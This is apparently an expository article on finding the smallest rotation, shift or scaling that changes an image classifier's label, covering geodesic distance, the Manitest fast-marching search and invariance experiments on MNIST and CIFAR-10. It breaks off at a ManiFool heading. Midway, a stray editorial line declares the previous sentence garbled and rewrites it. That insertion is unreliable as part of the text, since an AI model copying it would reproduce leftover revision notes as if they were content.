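# Adversarial rotations, translations and scalings: finding the smallest geometric change that fools an image classifier

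## How to measure the size of a rotation, shift or rescaling

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "seven". People still recognise an object when someone tilts the picture a little, slides it sideways or enlarges it. A classifier is invariant to those changes if its label also stays the same, but most classifiers are only partly invariant. For many pictures, a small rotation, shift or rescaling changes the label, and this is called a fooling transformation. Researchers search for the smallest one both to attack the classifier and to measure its invariance. The larger this smallest transformation is, the more invariant the classifier is on that picture.

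*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) shows a picture of a sorrel, a reddish-brown horse, which AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012, labels correctly. When the picture is slightly rotated, shifted, stretched and slanted, AlexNet labels the same horse a basset, a breed of dog. A person can hardly tell the two pictures apart.

Newer systems have this weakness too. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), shifting the images changed the answers of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, on roughly 16–17% of the images tested. Rotating them changed its answers more often.

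### An attack with a handful of parameters

Most research on fooling classifiers concerns pixel noise, where the attacker adds a small, carefully chosen amount to each pixel. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so a noise attack can change 268,203 numbers in each image. An attacker who can only rotate the picture controls one number, the angle, and shifts add two more. Rotations and shifts also happen without an attacker, since cameras tilt and objects rarely sit in the exact centre of the frame.

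The mathematics treats an image as a function I that gives a brightness I(x, y) to each point of the plane (a colour image is three such functions). A geometric transformation τ moves the points, and the brightness travels with them:

I_τ(x, y) = I(τ⁻¹(x, y)).

The inverse τ⁻¹ appears because the brightness at a point of the new picture is whatever stood at the place that point came from. A similarity transformation combines rotation by an angle θ, uniform scaling by a factor α, and a shift by t₁ and t₂. It sends the point (x, y) to

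x′ = α(x cos θ − y sin θ) + t₁,  y′ = α(x sin θ + y cos θ) + t₂,

so it has four parameters. An affine transformation has six, because it can also stretch the two directions by different amounts and slant the picture, though parallel lines stay parallel. A projective transformation has eight and can make parallel lines converge, as they do in a photograph of a wall taken from one side.

Each of these families is a transformation group, or Lie group. Applying two members in succession gives another member, every member has an inverse, the family includes the "do nothing" transformation e, and everything varies smoothly with the parameters. *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (Kanbak, 2017) gives two families that don't meet all these conditions. Shifts by whole pixels can be combined and undone, but they don't vary smoothly. Rotations between −90° and 90° vary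 smoothly, but two turns of 60° add up to 120°, which is outside the family. The conditions matter because a search may build a transformation from many small steps, and it needs derivatives to choose them.

Digital pictures are grids of pixels, and after a turn of ten degrees, the pixels of the new picture mostly correspond to points between the old ones. The usual remedy is to trace each new pixel back to its source point and interpolate, which means estimating the brightness there from the pixels nearby. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. This blurs the picture slightly, so even a pure rotation does more than move the picture's contents.

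The second choice is padding, which fills the empty strips that turning or shifting a picture leaves at its border. Zero padding fills them with black, while mirror padding reflects the picture at its edge. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a network with one kind and tested it with the other, accuracy dropped significantly. They also placed pictures on a larger black canvas so that no part of the original left the frame. Small rotations and shifts still fooled the networks, so lost corners don't fully explain the errors.

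### Two obvious measures, and why they fail

Finding the smallest transformation that fools a classifier requires a measure of size. Research on pixel noise uses a norm of the difference between the two pictures, such as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, and treats the pictures as similar when the norm is small. Engstrom and colleagues agree that a small norm means the pictures look alike, but they note that a small rotation can produce a large norm even though the picture still looks much the same.

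Parameter distance, the square root of the sum of the squared angle and shifts, is a poor measure of a geometric change because it adds degrees to pixels. A rotation of 10° looks larger than a shift of 3 pixels if the angle is in degrees, but much smaller if it is in radians, where it is 0.17. Kanbak gives the example of a quarter turn and a shift of 50 pixels, which have no obvious conversion between them. Parameter distance also doesn't depend on the image. A quarter turn with the same parameters transforms a photograph of a face but leaves a plain disc exactly as it was.

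The pixel distance ‖I_τ − I‖ between an image I and its transformed copy I_τ depends on the image and needs no exchange rate between rotation, shift and rescaling. However, it can fail to distinguish a small movement from a large one. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates this with a bright object on a black background. In one copy, the object is shifted just far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position. In another, it is moved much further and also rotated. Both copies are the same pixel distance from the original because, without overlap, the old and new objects each contribute in full, wherever the new one lies. A classifier that still recognises the object after the large movement should get a higher robustness score than one that copes only with the small movement, but pixel distance gives them the same score.

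### Distance along the transformation manifold

Fawzi and Frossard keep pixel distance but apply it only to tiny steps. A picture of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 brightness values, and so a single point in a space of 256 dimensions. If someone turns the picture gradually, the point traces a curve through that space. If they may also shift and rescale it, the possible positions form a curved surface of four dimensions. This is the transformation manifold of the picture, which the papers call the image appearance manifold:

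M(I) = { I_τ : τ in the group }.

Pixel distance is the length of the straight line between two points on this surface, and that line passes through the surrounding space. The images along it are cross-fades, with the object partly faded out in one place and partly faded in at another, rather than shifted or rotated versions of an image. The distance along the surface is longer, and it keeps growing after the objects no longer overlap.

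To measure it, take a path that starts at one transformed picture when t = 0 and reaches another when t = 1, and let I(t) be the picture at time t. The derivative dI/dt is itself a kind of picture, which records how fast each pixel is changing at that moment, and its norm is the speed of travel. The length of the path is the speed added up over time:

L = ∫₀¹ ‖dI/dt‖ dt.

In other words, cut the journey into very short steps, take the ordinary pixel distance of each one, and sum them.

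The same length can be calculated from the parameters. Write θ₁, …, θₚ for the p parameters of the group and ∂I/∂θᵢ for the change in the picture per unit of the i-th one. By the chain rule dI/dt is the sum of these derivative pictures, each multiplied by the speed θᵢ′ at which its parameter is moving. Squaring the norm of that sum produces every product of two derivative pictures, and a p-by-p matrix G collects them:

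Gᵢⱼ = ⟨∂I/∂θᵢ, ∂I/∂θⱼ⟩,  L = ∫₀¹ √(θ′ᵀ G θ′) dt.

The brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two pictures pixel by pixel and adding up the results. G is the single number ‖∂I/∂θ‖² for rotation alone, and a 2-by-2 matrix for rotation with scaling.

G puts degrees and pixels on a common scale, which parameter distance did not. Its diagonal entries give the squared change in the picture per unit of each parameter. The off-diagonal entries measure how far two parameters change the picture in the same way. If an object sits to the right of the picture's centre, for example, a slight turn about the centre moves it up or down much as a shift would. The matching entry of G is then large, and a turn combined with an opposite shift changes the picture by less than the sum of their separate effects, because they partly cancel. G also generally varies across the manifold,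 so a one-degree turn may change the picture little at one point and a lot at another.

The geodesic distance d(τ₁, τ₂) is the length of the shortest path on the manifold between the two transformed pictures. That path is hard to find. The Manitest method approximates the distance by fast marching, which spreads outwards from the original picture over a grid of parameters. The ManiFool method instead uses the length of one direct path.

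### The invariance score

With a distance available, Fawzi and Frossard define the score of a classifier f on a single image I as

Δ(I; f) = min d(e, τ) / ‖I‖  over all τ in the group with f(I_τ) ≠ f(I).

The decision boundary is the set of images where the classifier switches labels. So Δ is the distance from the original picture to the nearest decision boundary, measured along the transformation manifold. Dividing by the norm ‖I‖ makes scores comparable across pictures. If every brightness value doubles, the distances and the norm both double, so the score stays the same. A score of 1 means that the shortest path along the manifold to a new label is as long as the pixel distance between the picture and an all-black one.

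The classifier's invariance score is the average of Δ over the distribution of images it has to handle. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so in practice one estimates the score by averaging Δ over a random sample large enough to keep the uncertainty small. A higher score means a more invariant classifier.

Each score applies only to the group of transformations it was measured over. Allowing more kinds of transformation can lower the score but never raise it, because every earlier fooling transformation is still available and there may be shorter routes to one. A score for shifts alone is therefore not directly comparable with one for similarity transformations. Δ is also a minimum over infinitely many transformations, so finding one that fools the classifier shows only that Δ is no larger than the distance to it. A weak search overestimates Δ, which makes the classifier look more invariant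 than it is.

### A worked example: one round spot

One example is a blurred white spot on a black background, with brightness exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²), where s is the width of the spot. The picture covers the whole plane, so it has no border and needs no padding. Its norm is s√π.

Shift the spot to the right. The derivative picture is positive on the side the spot is moving towards and negative on the side it is leaving, and its norm works out at √(π/2) per pixel of shift, wherever the spot happens to be. Because the cost per pixel never varies, the manifold of shifted spots has the geometry of a flat sheet, and the direct shift is the shortest path. A shift by a pixels has length a√(π/2). Dividing by the norm of the picture gives

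normalised geodesic distance = a/(s√2).

For the straight pixel distance, the inner product of the old and the new spot falls off as exp(−a²/4s²), which leads to

normalised pixel distance = √(2(1 − exp(−a²/4s²))).

For a spot of width s = 2 pixels the two measures compare as follows.

| Shift a (pixels) | Geodesic distance | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 3.54 | 1.41 |
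| 20 | 7.07 | 1.41 |

The pixel distance and the geodesic distance agree to two decimals for a one-pixel shift but differ visibly at three pixels. By ten pixels the pixel distance has reached its maximum of √2, so it cannot distinguish a classifier that is fooled at ten pixels from one that is fooled only at twenty. The geodesic distance doubles between ten and twenty pixels.

Scaling and rotation go onto the same scale. Enlarging the spot by half costs 0.71, exactly as much as moving it two pixels. Rotating it about its own centre costs nothing at all, since the picture does not change and the derivative with respect to the angle is zero. Put the same spot ten pixels away from the centre of rotation, allow rotations only, and a turn of 30° carries it 5.2 pixels along an arc, at a cost of 1.85. One rotation can thus be free for one picture and expensive for another, which is what a measure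 of the effect on the picture ought to show. (A free transformation is awkward for some algorithms, because G then has no inverse. Kanbak assumes that natural photographs never have the perfect symmetry that would cause this.)

The flat sheet is a special case. In *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, Donoho and Grimes ask which families of pictures of a moving object are flat in this sense, meaning that distances between pictures match distances in an ordinary flat space of parameters. According to *Learning Manifolds in the Wild*, the match fails for all but the simplest families. For a photograph of a horse, there is no formula for the distance, so it has to be found by numerical search.

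### Tangent distance, the older idea

This geometry was used to classify handwritten digits well before present-day networks. In the early 1990s, *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, by Simard, Le Cun and Denker, classified each new digit by finding the nearest stored example and copying its label. Plain pixel distance can easily pick the wrong example. The paper shows a 9 that is closer to a stored 4 than to a stored 9, because the two 9s differ in slant and line thickness.

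Tangent distance approximates the distance between the two transformation manifolds, which is the distance between the digits once each has been turned, shifted and scaled to match the other as well as possible. The manifolds have no simple formula, and a search for their closest points can get stuck in local minima. Tangent distance therefore replaces each manifold with its tangent space, the flat approximation that touches it at the original picture. This space consists of the picture plus any linear combination of the derivative pictures ∂I/∂θᵢ, which also make up G. Finding the shortest distance between two flat spaces is a least-squares problem that can be solved quickly and exactly.

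The tangent distance experiment used seven transformations, including one that thickened or thinned the pen stroke. Labelling 2,007 test digits from US mail envelopes by their nearest stored example gave an error rate of 2.6% with tangent distance and 5.9% with plain pixel distance. The research group's best neural network had an error rate of 3.3%, and people labelling the same digits by hand got about 2.5% wrong. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) still uses tangent distance, in a network that represents each class by a flat space of possible images instead of a single stored one.

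Tangent distance is meant to ignore a shift, so that a shifted 9 still counts as close to the original, whereas geodesic distance is meant to measure how large the shift was. For the two-pixel-wide spot, when only the original's manifold is approximated as flat, a one-pixel shift gives a tangent distance of 0.10 and a geodesic distance of 0.35. At three pixels the tangent distance rises to 0.70 because the flat approximation no longer fits.

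The flat approximation stops fitting sooner where the manifold is more curved, and the curvature can be severe. Simard and colleagues note that as a handwritten 3 moves upwards, a pixel at the top middle goes from black to white three times, once for each stroke that passes over it. Vural and Frossard (2014), in *A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance*, prove a bound on the error in estimating a transformation with the flat approximation. For noise-free pictures, the bound grows in proportion to the curvature and to the square of the size of the transformation. Blurring both pictures helps by flattening the manifold, until the blur starts to magnify the effect of noise. Geodesic distance avoids the flat approximation's error by taking new derivatives at every point along the path, but this requires more computation.

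### Where the measure falls short

Geodesic distance can differ from how people judge the size of a change. Steadily shrinking the spot in the example until it disappears covers a distance of √2, or about 1.41, the same as moving it four pixels. A person is unlikely to consider those changes equal. Simard and colleagues saw a related danger in their own method, since two different pictures become identical if both may shrink to a point.

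Engstrom and colleagues object that the geodesic measure is harder to interpret than a range of allowed parameters, such as rotations up to 30° and shifts up to a tenth of the picture's width. They have a point. An engineer who wants to know how far a camera can tilt has little use for a score of 1.06. But with a range of parameters, somebody still has to decide how many degrees of rotation count as much as a one-pixel shift. The geodesic score seems to me the better tool for ranking two classifiers on the same pictures, because it doesn't leave that choice open.

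The last sentence above was garbled. It should read: "The geodesic score is better for ranking two classifiers on the same pictures, because it doesn't require such a decision."

In 2005 Wakin, Donoho and colleagues showed in *The multiscale structure of non-differentiable image manifolds* that pictures with perfectly sharp edges have manifolds that are nowhere differentiable, so dI/dt does not exist. For example, shifting a crisp white disc of radius r by a small distance a changes two thin crescents with a total area of about 4ra, so the pixel distance is about √(4ra). If the shift is split into N equal steps, the summed distance is about √(4raN), which grows without limit as N increases. Pixel grids and bilinear interpolation keep the length finite by softening every edge, but the path length for a crisp picture then depends partly on how much they soften it.

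The last limit is that the condition f(I_τ) ≠ f(I) requires only a different label. Kanbak and colleagues count any change of label as a misclassification, but the new label may be correct. This can happen when the classifier had the original picture wrong, or when the transformation changes what the picture shows, as when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9. A long enough shift under zero padding also pushes the object out of the frame and leaves nothing to recognise. These cases matter little for a fragile classifier, whose label changes long before a person would be unsure what the picture shows. They matter more as classifiers improve, because the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's label may then be one that would change a person's label too.

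## Manitest: searching outwards from the original image by fast marching

Manitest tries transformations in order of increasing geodesic distance until the classifier's label changes. Fawzi and Frossard introduced it in 2015 because some existing tests of invariance covered only one kind of change, such as rotation, or worked only on neural networks, while others required somebody to build a new data set of transformed images. Manitest requires only the classifier's label for each image, so it can compare a neural network with a different kind of classifier.

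Manitest needs the distances to try transformations in order of distance, but for most pictures there is no formula for them. It therefore calculates the distances and tests the labels in the same sweep.

### The Eikonal equation

Let u(τ) be the geodesic distance d(e, τ) between the original image and its copy transformed by τ. We can think of u(τ) as the time a wave takes to reach τ if it starts at the original image and spreads through the parameter space. The more a small parameter change in a given direction alters the image, the more slowly the wave travels in that direction.

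The matrix G from the definition of path length determines these speeds. A small parameter change v has length ‖v‖_G = √(vᵀGv). Over the same change, the distance u rises by about ∇u · v, where the gradient ∇u lists how fast u grows with each parameter. The rise can't exceed the length of the step, because the step would then be a short cut that u had failed to take into account. Along the shortest path, the rise and the length are equal. So the largest value of ∇u · v / ‖v‖_G over all directions v is exactly 1. Working out that maximum gives the Eikonal equation:

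√(∇uᵀ G⁻¹ ∇u) = 1 for every τ other than e,  with u(e) = 0.

The blurred spot from the worked example satisfies the equation. When only shifts are allowed, G is π/2 times the identity matrix, and u is √(π/2) times the length of the shift. The gradient of u has norm √(π/2) everywhere, and the factor G⁻¹ makes the left side equal 1. When only rotation is allowed, the equation reduces to du/dθ = ‖∂I/∂θ‖ for positive angles, so u is the accumulated change in the picture as it turns.

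The same equation can describe other things that spread from a starting point. Jbabdi, Bellec and colleagues (2007), in *Accurate Anisotropic Fast Marching for Diffusion-Based Geodesic Tractography*, used it to trace nerve fibres in brain scans, with a wave that travels faster along a fibre than across it. If the speed is the same in every direction, the equation simplifies to |∇u| = 1/speed. The solution u also gives the shortest path from the starting point to any other point, which can be traced backwards from that other point by repeatedly stepping against the direction G⁻¹∇u until the path reaches the starting point.

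Where two different shortest paths tie, u has a crease and no gradient, so the equation can't hold there in the ordinary sense. Mathematicians instead use a viscosity solution, which can have only certain kinds of crease. Fawzi and Frossard rely on a theorem that the geodesic distance is the only viscosity solution as long as G varies continuously.

### The search

Fast marching solves the equation approximately on a regular grid. Each grid point, or node, is one combination of parameters, such as "turn by 9° and enlarge by a tenth". Every node carries a provisional distance U and a tag, which is either "known" (the distance is final) or "unknown" (it may still fall). At the start, U is 0 at the identity e and infinite everywhere else, and every node is unknown. The method then repeats three steps:

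1. Choose the unknown node with the smallest U and tag it as known.
2. Transform the original picture with that node's parameters and run the classifier on the result. If the label differs from the original label, stop and return U divided by the norm of the picture.
3. Otherwise, recalculate U for each unknown neighbour of the node, and keep the new value if it is smaller than the old one.

Apart from the label test, this is almost the same as Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find the shortest route through a road network. Both algorithms can finalise the nearest unknown node because any other route to it would have to leave the known region through a node that is at least as far away. As *K-functions for point processes on complex surfaces* (2026) explains, no later update can reduce the distance of a finished node. Manitest therefore visits nodes in increasing order of U, so the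 first node it reaches with a changed label is the fooling node with the smallest U on the grid.

The two algorithms differ in how they recalculate U. Dijkstra's algorithm allows travel only along the edges that join neighbouring nodes. Fast marching also allows paths that cut through the triangles between nodes, a contrast that Raviv, Bronstein and colleagues (2010), in *Affine-invariant geodesic geometry of deformable 3D shapes*, draw for distances on surfaces. Suppose that τ is unknown, and that a and b are two known neighbours that form a triangle with it. The path to τ may cross the side from a to b at any point, so the update looks for the best crossing point:

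U(τ) = min over t from 0 to 1 of  [ t U(a) + (1 − t) U(b) + ‖t a + (1 − t) b − τ‖_G ].

The first two terms estimate the distance to the crossing point by interpolating linearly between the values at a and b. The last term is the length of the remaining straight segment, calculated with G evaluated at τ. The minimum has a closed form because finding it only requires solving a quadratic equation. Manitest compares the result with the old U(τ) and with the distance obtained by travelling along the edge from the newly known node, and keeps the smallest of the three.

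Manitest creates nodes only when the search reaches their neighbourhood, so it avoids calculating G for transformations far beyond the nearest one that fools the classifier. Fawzi and Frossard capped the search at 50,000 iterations in case no transformation changed the label, but none of their searches reached the cap.

### One update on a unit grid

For example, on a two-parameter grid with a spacing of 1, where G is the identity matrix everywhere, geodesic distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The search starts at (0, 0), where U = 0. Its four neighbours, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), each get U = 1.

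Now consider the diagonal node (1, 1), whose true distance is √2, or about 1.414. Suppose that (1, 0) becomes known before (0, 1) does. At that moment (1, 1) has only one known neighbour, so the update can use only the edge, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. When (0, 1) also becomes known, the two known nodes form a triangle with (1, 1). Both have U = 1, so the estimated distance is 1 at every point on the line between them. The best crossing point is therefore the one closest to (1, 1), which is the midpoint (½, ½), at a distance of 1/√2. The new value is

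U(1, 1) = 1 + 1/√2 ≈ 1.707.

*Marine Applications of the Fast Marching Method* gives a quadratic form of the update for wave fronts on a map, which leads to the same answer. With both neighbours at 1, the equation is (U − 1)² + (U − 1)² = 1.

Dijkstra's algorithm along the grid edges stays at 2. Fast marching gets closer to 1.414 but is still 21% too high, because it treats the wave front as straight between the two neighbours. The front is a circle that has already passed the midpoint (½, ½), so the true distance to that point is 0.707, while the update uses 1.

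A finer grid reduces this error. The next table gives the distance to the same point when the spacing is halved and halved again.

| Grid spacing | Dijkstra along edges | Fast marching | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.707 | 1.414 |
| ½ | 2.000 | 1.626 | 1.414 |
| ¼ | 2.000 | 1.559 | 1.414 |

A finer grid doesn't reduce the error of Dijkstra's algorithm, because a staircase of small steps is as long as a staircase of large ones. The fast marching error falls from 21% to 15% and then to 10% as the grid gets finer. Mirebeau (2012) describes fast marching and most of its variants as first-order methods, so the error normally shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. It shrinks more slowly here because the front curves sharply near its starting point. Manitest works close to that point, since a search that ends at a shift of three pixels has covered only six grid steps.

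### The cost of adding parameters

If the search visits N nodes, keeping track of them takes time proportional to N log N. The log N factor comes from a heap, a data structure that keeps the nearest unknown node at the top and needs about log N operations to reorder after each change. The search must also transform the image and run the classifier once for every visited node, so a slow classifier makes the whole search slow.

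N grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Kanbak gives a small example in which the target is a few steps from the start. The search needs at least 3 iterations with one parameter, 9 with two and 27 with three, because it has to finish every nearer node in all directions first. Each iteration also takes more computation as parameters are added. Between a node and its neighbour, the search has to check a single piece of grid with one parameter, two triangles with two and four tetrahedra with three.

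The number of nodes grows quickly with each added parameter. At the spacing that Fawzi and Frossard used, for example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, in half-pixel steps, make 13 × 13 = 169 nodes. Eleven rotation angles raise the number to 1,859, and eleven scales raise it to 20,449. An affine transformation has two more parameters, and with eleven values for each, the grid would have about 2.5 million nodes, fifty times the cap on iterations.

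Fawzi and Frossard didn't consider the exponential growth a serious limitation, since they were mainly interested in groups with at most six parameters. But six were already too many for Kanbak, who left Manitest out of the 2017 experiments on affine and projective transformations because it would have taken too long, even with small pictures of digits and a network with two convolutional layers. For the four-parameter similarity group, Kanbak and colleagues found that Manitest took an average of 29.5 seconds per digit, compared with 3.1 seconds for their own method, ManiFool.

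### Whether the result is really minimal

Kanbak and colleagues say that Manitest is guaranteed to find the smallest fooling transformation "in the discretized search space". The qualification matters because the grid contains very few of the transformations in the group.

Fawzi and Frossard used steps of half a pixel for shifts, 0.1 for the scale factor and π/20 radians, or 9°, for rotation in all their experiments. If every rotation of 10° or more changes the classifier's label, a search over rotations alone passes the node at 9° and stops at 18°, so it reports nearly twice the true angle. Angles that fool the classifier can also be scattered among angles that don't, so if the label changes at 4° and changes back before 9°, the search misses that change. A search with more parameters may still find a nearby combination of rotation and shift that fools the classifier.

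The rotation step is also coarse compared with the shift step. For the two-pixel-wide spot ten pixels from the centre, a 9° turn moves the spot 1.6 pixels and adds 0.56 to the normalised distance, while a half-pixel shift adds 0.18. Fawzi and Frossard report average scores for digits between 0.6 and 2.1, so a single rotation step can be a large fraction of a score. Kanbak reports that on some digits ManiFool, which isn't tied to a grid, found a smaller fooling transformation than Manitest did, generally because the fooling point lay between Manitest's nodes. A finer grid would find more of these points, but halving all four steps of the similarity group multiplies the number of nodes by sixteen.

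Another error comes from the distances themselves, and a finer grid may not remove it. Fast marching is consistent, meaning that its answer approaches the true distance as the grid gets finer, when G is proportional to the identity matrix at every node. The wave then spreads at the same speed in all directions. In the geometry of transformed pictures, the speed usually depends on direction, and the metric is called anisotropic. Mirebeau (2012), in *Anisotropic Fast-Marching on cartesian grids using Lattice Basis Reduction*, adds that the original method also works for a diagonal G, where the fast and slow directions line up with the grid axes. The error arises when the off-diagonal entries are large, as they are when a turn and a shift change the picture in much the same way.

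Suppose that, in grid units, G has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.8 in both off-diagonal ones. Turning one step then has length 1, as does shifting one step. Turning one step while shifting one step the opposite way has length √(1 + 1 − 1.6) ≈ 0.63, because the two changes mostly cancel. The wave therefore reaches the diagonal node (1, −1) before either of the nodes (1, 0) and (0, −1) that lie between it and the start. Fast marching calculates the diagonal node's value only after those two are known, each with U = 1, and gets 1 + 0.32 = 1.32, about twice the correct value. Part of this error comes from treating the front as straight on the unit grid, and a finer grid would reduce it. But fast marching also visits the nodes in the wrong order, so the search may stop at a fooling transformation that is not the nearest one even among the nodes.

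Mirebeau measures anisotropy by the ratio between the greatest and smallest lengths that the metric G assigns to a unit step. In the example above, the ratio is 3. With four neighbours per node, as in Fawzi and Frossard's explanatory diagram, there is no guarantee for a non-diagonal G at any ratio above 1. With eight neighbours, the guarantee extends to 1 + √2, or about 2.4. Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that their metric exceeds the theoretical limit. They report that the anisotropy is generally not very large near the original image and that the distances are accurate in practice if the steps are small enough, but they give no figures for either observation.

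Kanbak later checked the distances on 200 handwritten digits, each with three random shifts, using a 0.1-pixel grid. The average fast marching distance was 2.52. Adding up small pixel distances along the direct path gave results 0.11 lower on average, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.9988. Kanbak attributes the gap to the direct measure, which underestimates length because it replaces each small piece of a curve with a straight line. Fast marching's overestimate on diagonals, seen on the unit grid, would also produce a gap in this direction. The agreement is reassuring for shifts, but shifts are the easy case because G barely changes from one to another. The grid was also five times finer than the one in the Manitest experiments. The check doesn't cover rotations combined with shifts, where cancellation is likely to be stronger.

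Better solvers exist. Jbabdi and colleagues surround each point of a brain scan with 48 triangles, so that the wave can arrive from any side. Their distances stayed close to the exact ones even when the largest eigenvalue of their matrix was 50 times the smallest. Mirebeau's 2012 method chooses each node's neighbours to suit the local G, and handles any continuous metric with little extra computation. However, it works only in two or three dimensions, and similarity transformations need four. *Riemannian fast-marching on cartesian grids using Voronoi's first reduction of quadratic forms* (Mirebeau, 2017) presents a later solver for strong anisotropy, with tests in up to five dimensions. *A narrow band method for non-causal discretizations of anisotropic eikonal equations* (2026) continues research on such solvers. Fawzi and Frossard note that Manitest could use methods of this kind, but leave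 this for future work. A better solver would correct the distances between nodes but would still miss any transformations that lie between them.

### Four classifiers of handwritten digits

Fawzi and Frossard first applied Manitest to MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. They compared four classifiers:

- A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each digit.
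- An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares the new picture with stored training pictures, and gives more influence to those at a small pixel distance.
- A convolutional neural network slides small learned filters across the picture. This one had two layers of 5 × 5 filters, each followed by max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in every 2 × 2 window.
- A scattering transform also filters the picture, but with filters that mathematicians designed in advance to tolerate small deformations. A simple statistical classifier, based on principal component analysis, then assigns the label.

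The table gives the percentage of test digits each classifier got wrong, followed by its invariance score for three groups of transformations.

| | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Convolutional network | Scattering transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Rotations and scalings | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Similarity transformations | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

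The two SVMs have the lowest scores in every group. Fawzi and Frossard expected this, because the other two classifiers pool information from neighbouring positions, while the SVMs treat each pixel position separately. Every classifier scores lowest on similarity transformations because that group contains the other two. For the two-pixel-wide spot, a score of 1.7 would correspond to a shift of 4.8 pixels, and a score of 2.1 to a shift of 5.9 pixels. The strokes of a digit are usually thinner than that spot, so a shorter shift gives the same score.

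Fawzi and Frossard also report scores for one picture of a 4, using only rotations and scalings. The linear SVM scores 0.05 and changes its label after a slight rescaling. The RBF SVM scores 1.2 and the convolutional network 1.6. The scattering classifier scores 2.2 and changes its label only after a large rescaling combined with a rotation. They also map the combinations of angle and scale at which each classifier still returns "4". The network and the scattering classifier both do so over a wide range of sizes for this digit, but only for moderate rotations. This difference isn't visible in a single score, which records only the nearest point at which the label changes.

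### Similar error, different invariance

The convolutional network and the scattering classifier have similar error rates on MNIST, 0.7% and 0.8%, but their scores for shifts are 1.7 and 2.1. Test error covers only the positions, angles and sizes that occur in the test set. MNIST digits are centred and scaled to a standard size, so two classifiers can agree on nearly all of them and still behave differently once the digits move. For a scanner that often feeds paper in off-centre, the error rates are little help in choosing between the two, but the shift scores are a reason to prefer the scattering classifier. For rotation and scaling, the network scores slightly higher, 1.9 against 1.8.

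A high invariance score doesn't show that a classifier is accurate either, so the two numbers need to be read together. No transformation can change the output of a classifier that labels every image "seven", so its score has no upper limit.

The gap of 0.4 for shifts is more convincing than the gap of 0.1 for similarity transformations, which is too small to show much. Fawzi and Frossard chose their sample to keep statistical uncertainty small, but they give no error margins with the scores. Their paper reports Manitest averages of 1.7 for shifts and 1.5 for similarity transformations. Using the same network design on 1,000 MNIST digits, Kanbak got 1.38 and 1.23, and Kanbak and colleagues later got 1.54 and 1.25. Differences in procedure may explain some of this. Both later studies measured the transformations along the direct path instead of using fast marching distances, and Kanbak's averages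 include only the digits on which ManiFool also succeeded (61% for shifts). A change of procedure would probably move all classifiers' scores in the same direction, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the values.

### Learning invariance from transformed copies

Data augmentation means adding distorted copies of the training pictures to the training set. It was already common practice in 2015 because it reduces errors, but nobody had a good measure of its effect on invariance. Fawzi and Frossard trained the two SVMs on MNIST with increasing numbers of randomly transformed digits. The transformations shifted each digit by at most 3 pixels in each direction, scaled it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and rotated it by at most 0.2 radians, or about 11°.

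Both SVMs became more invariant to similarity transformations as the number of copies grew. The RBF SVM's invariance rose by about 50%, which would take it from 1.1 to around 1.6. This made it more invariant than the convolutional network and level with the scattering classifier, whose filters were designed for invariance. An RBF SVM has no built-in means of recognising a shifted digit, so the whole gain came from the extra examples.

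The comparison with the network is uneven, since the network was trained without augmentation and might have improved with it too. The copies also came from the same family of transformations that Manitest then searched, so the experiment doesn't show whether the SVM would cope better with changes it had not seen, such as slanting. It does show that a ranking of classifiers by invariance depends on the training data as much as on the design, so an invariance score for "an RBF SVM" or "a convolutional network" means little without a description of the classifier's training.

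### Depth and invariance on CIFAR-10

The second set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. Fawzi and Frossard built three convolutional networks with one, two and three layers. Each layer applied 5 × 5 filters and then pooled the responses over 3 × 3 windows. They made each deeper network by keeping the layers of the previous one fixed and adding a new layer on top.

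The test errors were 35.6% with one layer, 25.0% with two and 22.7% with three. Each added layer increased invariance to shifts, to rotations combined with scalings, and to similarity transformations. The third layer reduced the error by only 2.3 percentage points but raised the invariance score strongly, so here too the change in error did not reflect the change in invariance. Earlier studies had found that invariance increases with depth, but only for one parameter at a time, such as the angle of rotation. Manitest extended the finding to combinations of four parameters.

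Because the lower layers stayed fixed, the gain must come from the layer added on top. But each new layer brought more filters and another round of pooling as well as depth, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Pooling by itself makes a network less sensitive to exact positions. The networks were also small, even for 2015. AlexNet had eight layers in 2012, and later networks were much deeper, so the scores aren't direct evidence about the classifiers in use today.

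The CIFAR-10 scores were generally much lower than those for MNIST, and Fawzi and Frossard suggest that invariance is harder to achieve on photographs. Part of the gap may come from how the score is normalised. Adding the same brightness to every pixel leaves the derivative pictures unchanged, except at the border, but increases the norm of the picture and so lowers the score. The black background of an MNIST digit adds nothing to the norm, while the whole background of a photograph counts towards it. This affects comparisons between data sets, but not comparisons between classifiers on the same pictures.

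The transformed photographs are better evidence that the networks were fragile. Fawzi and Frossard took pictures that the three-layer network had labelled correctly, sorted them by their scores for similarity transformations, and printed each one beside the nearest transformed version that the network labelled differently. For pictures with an average score or less, the two versions are hard to tell apart. The change is easy to see only in the highest-scoring pictures, and even there a person would probably still recognise the object.

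## ManiFool: following the classifier's gradient along the manifold

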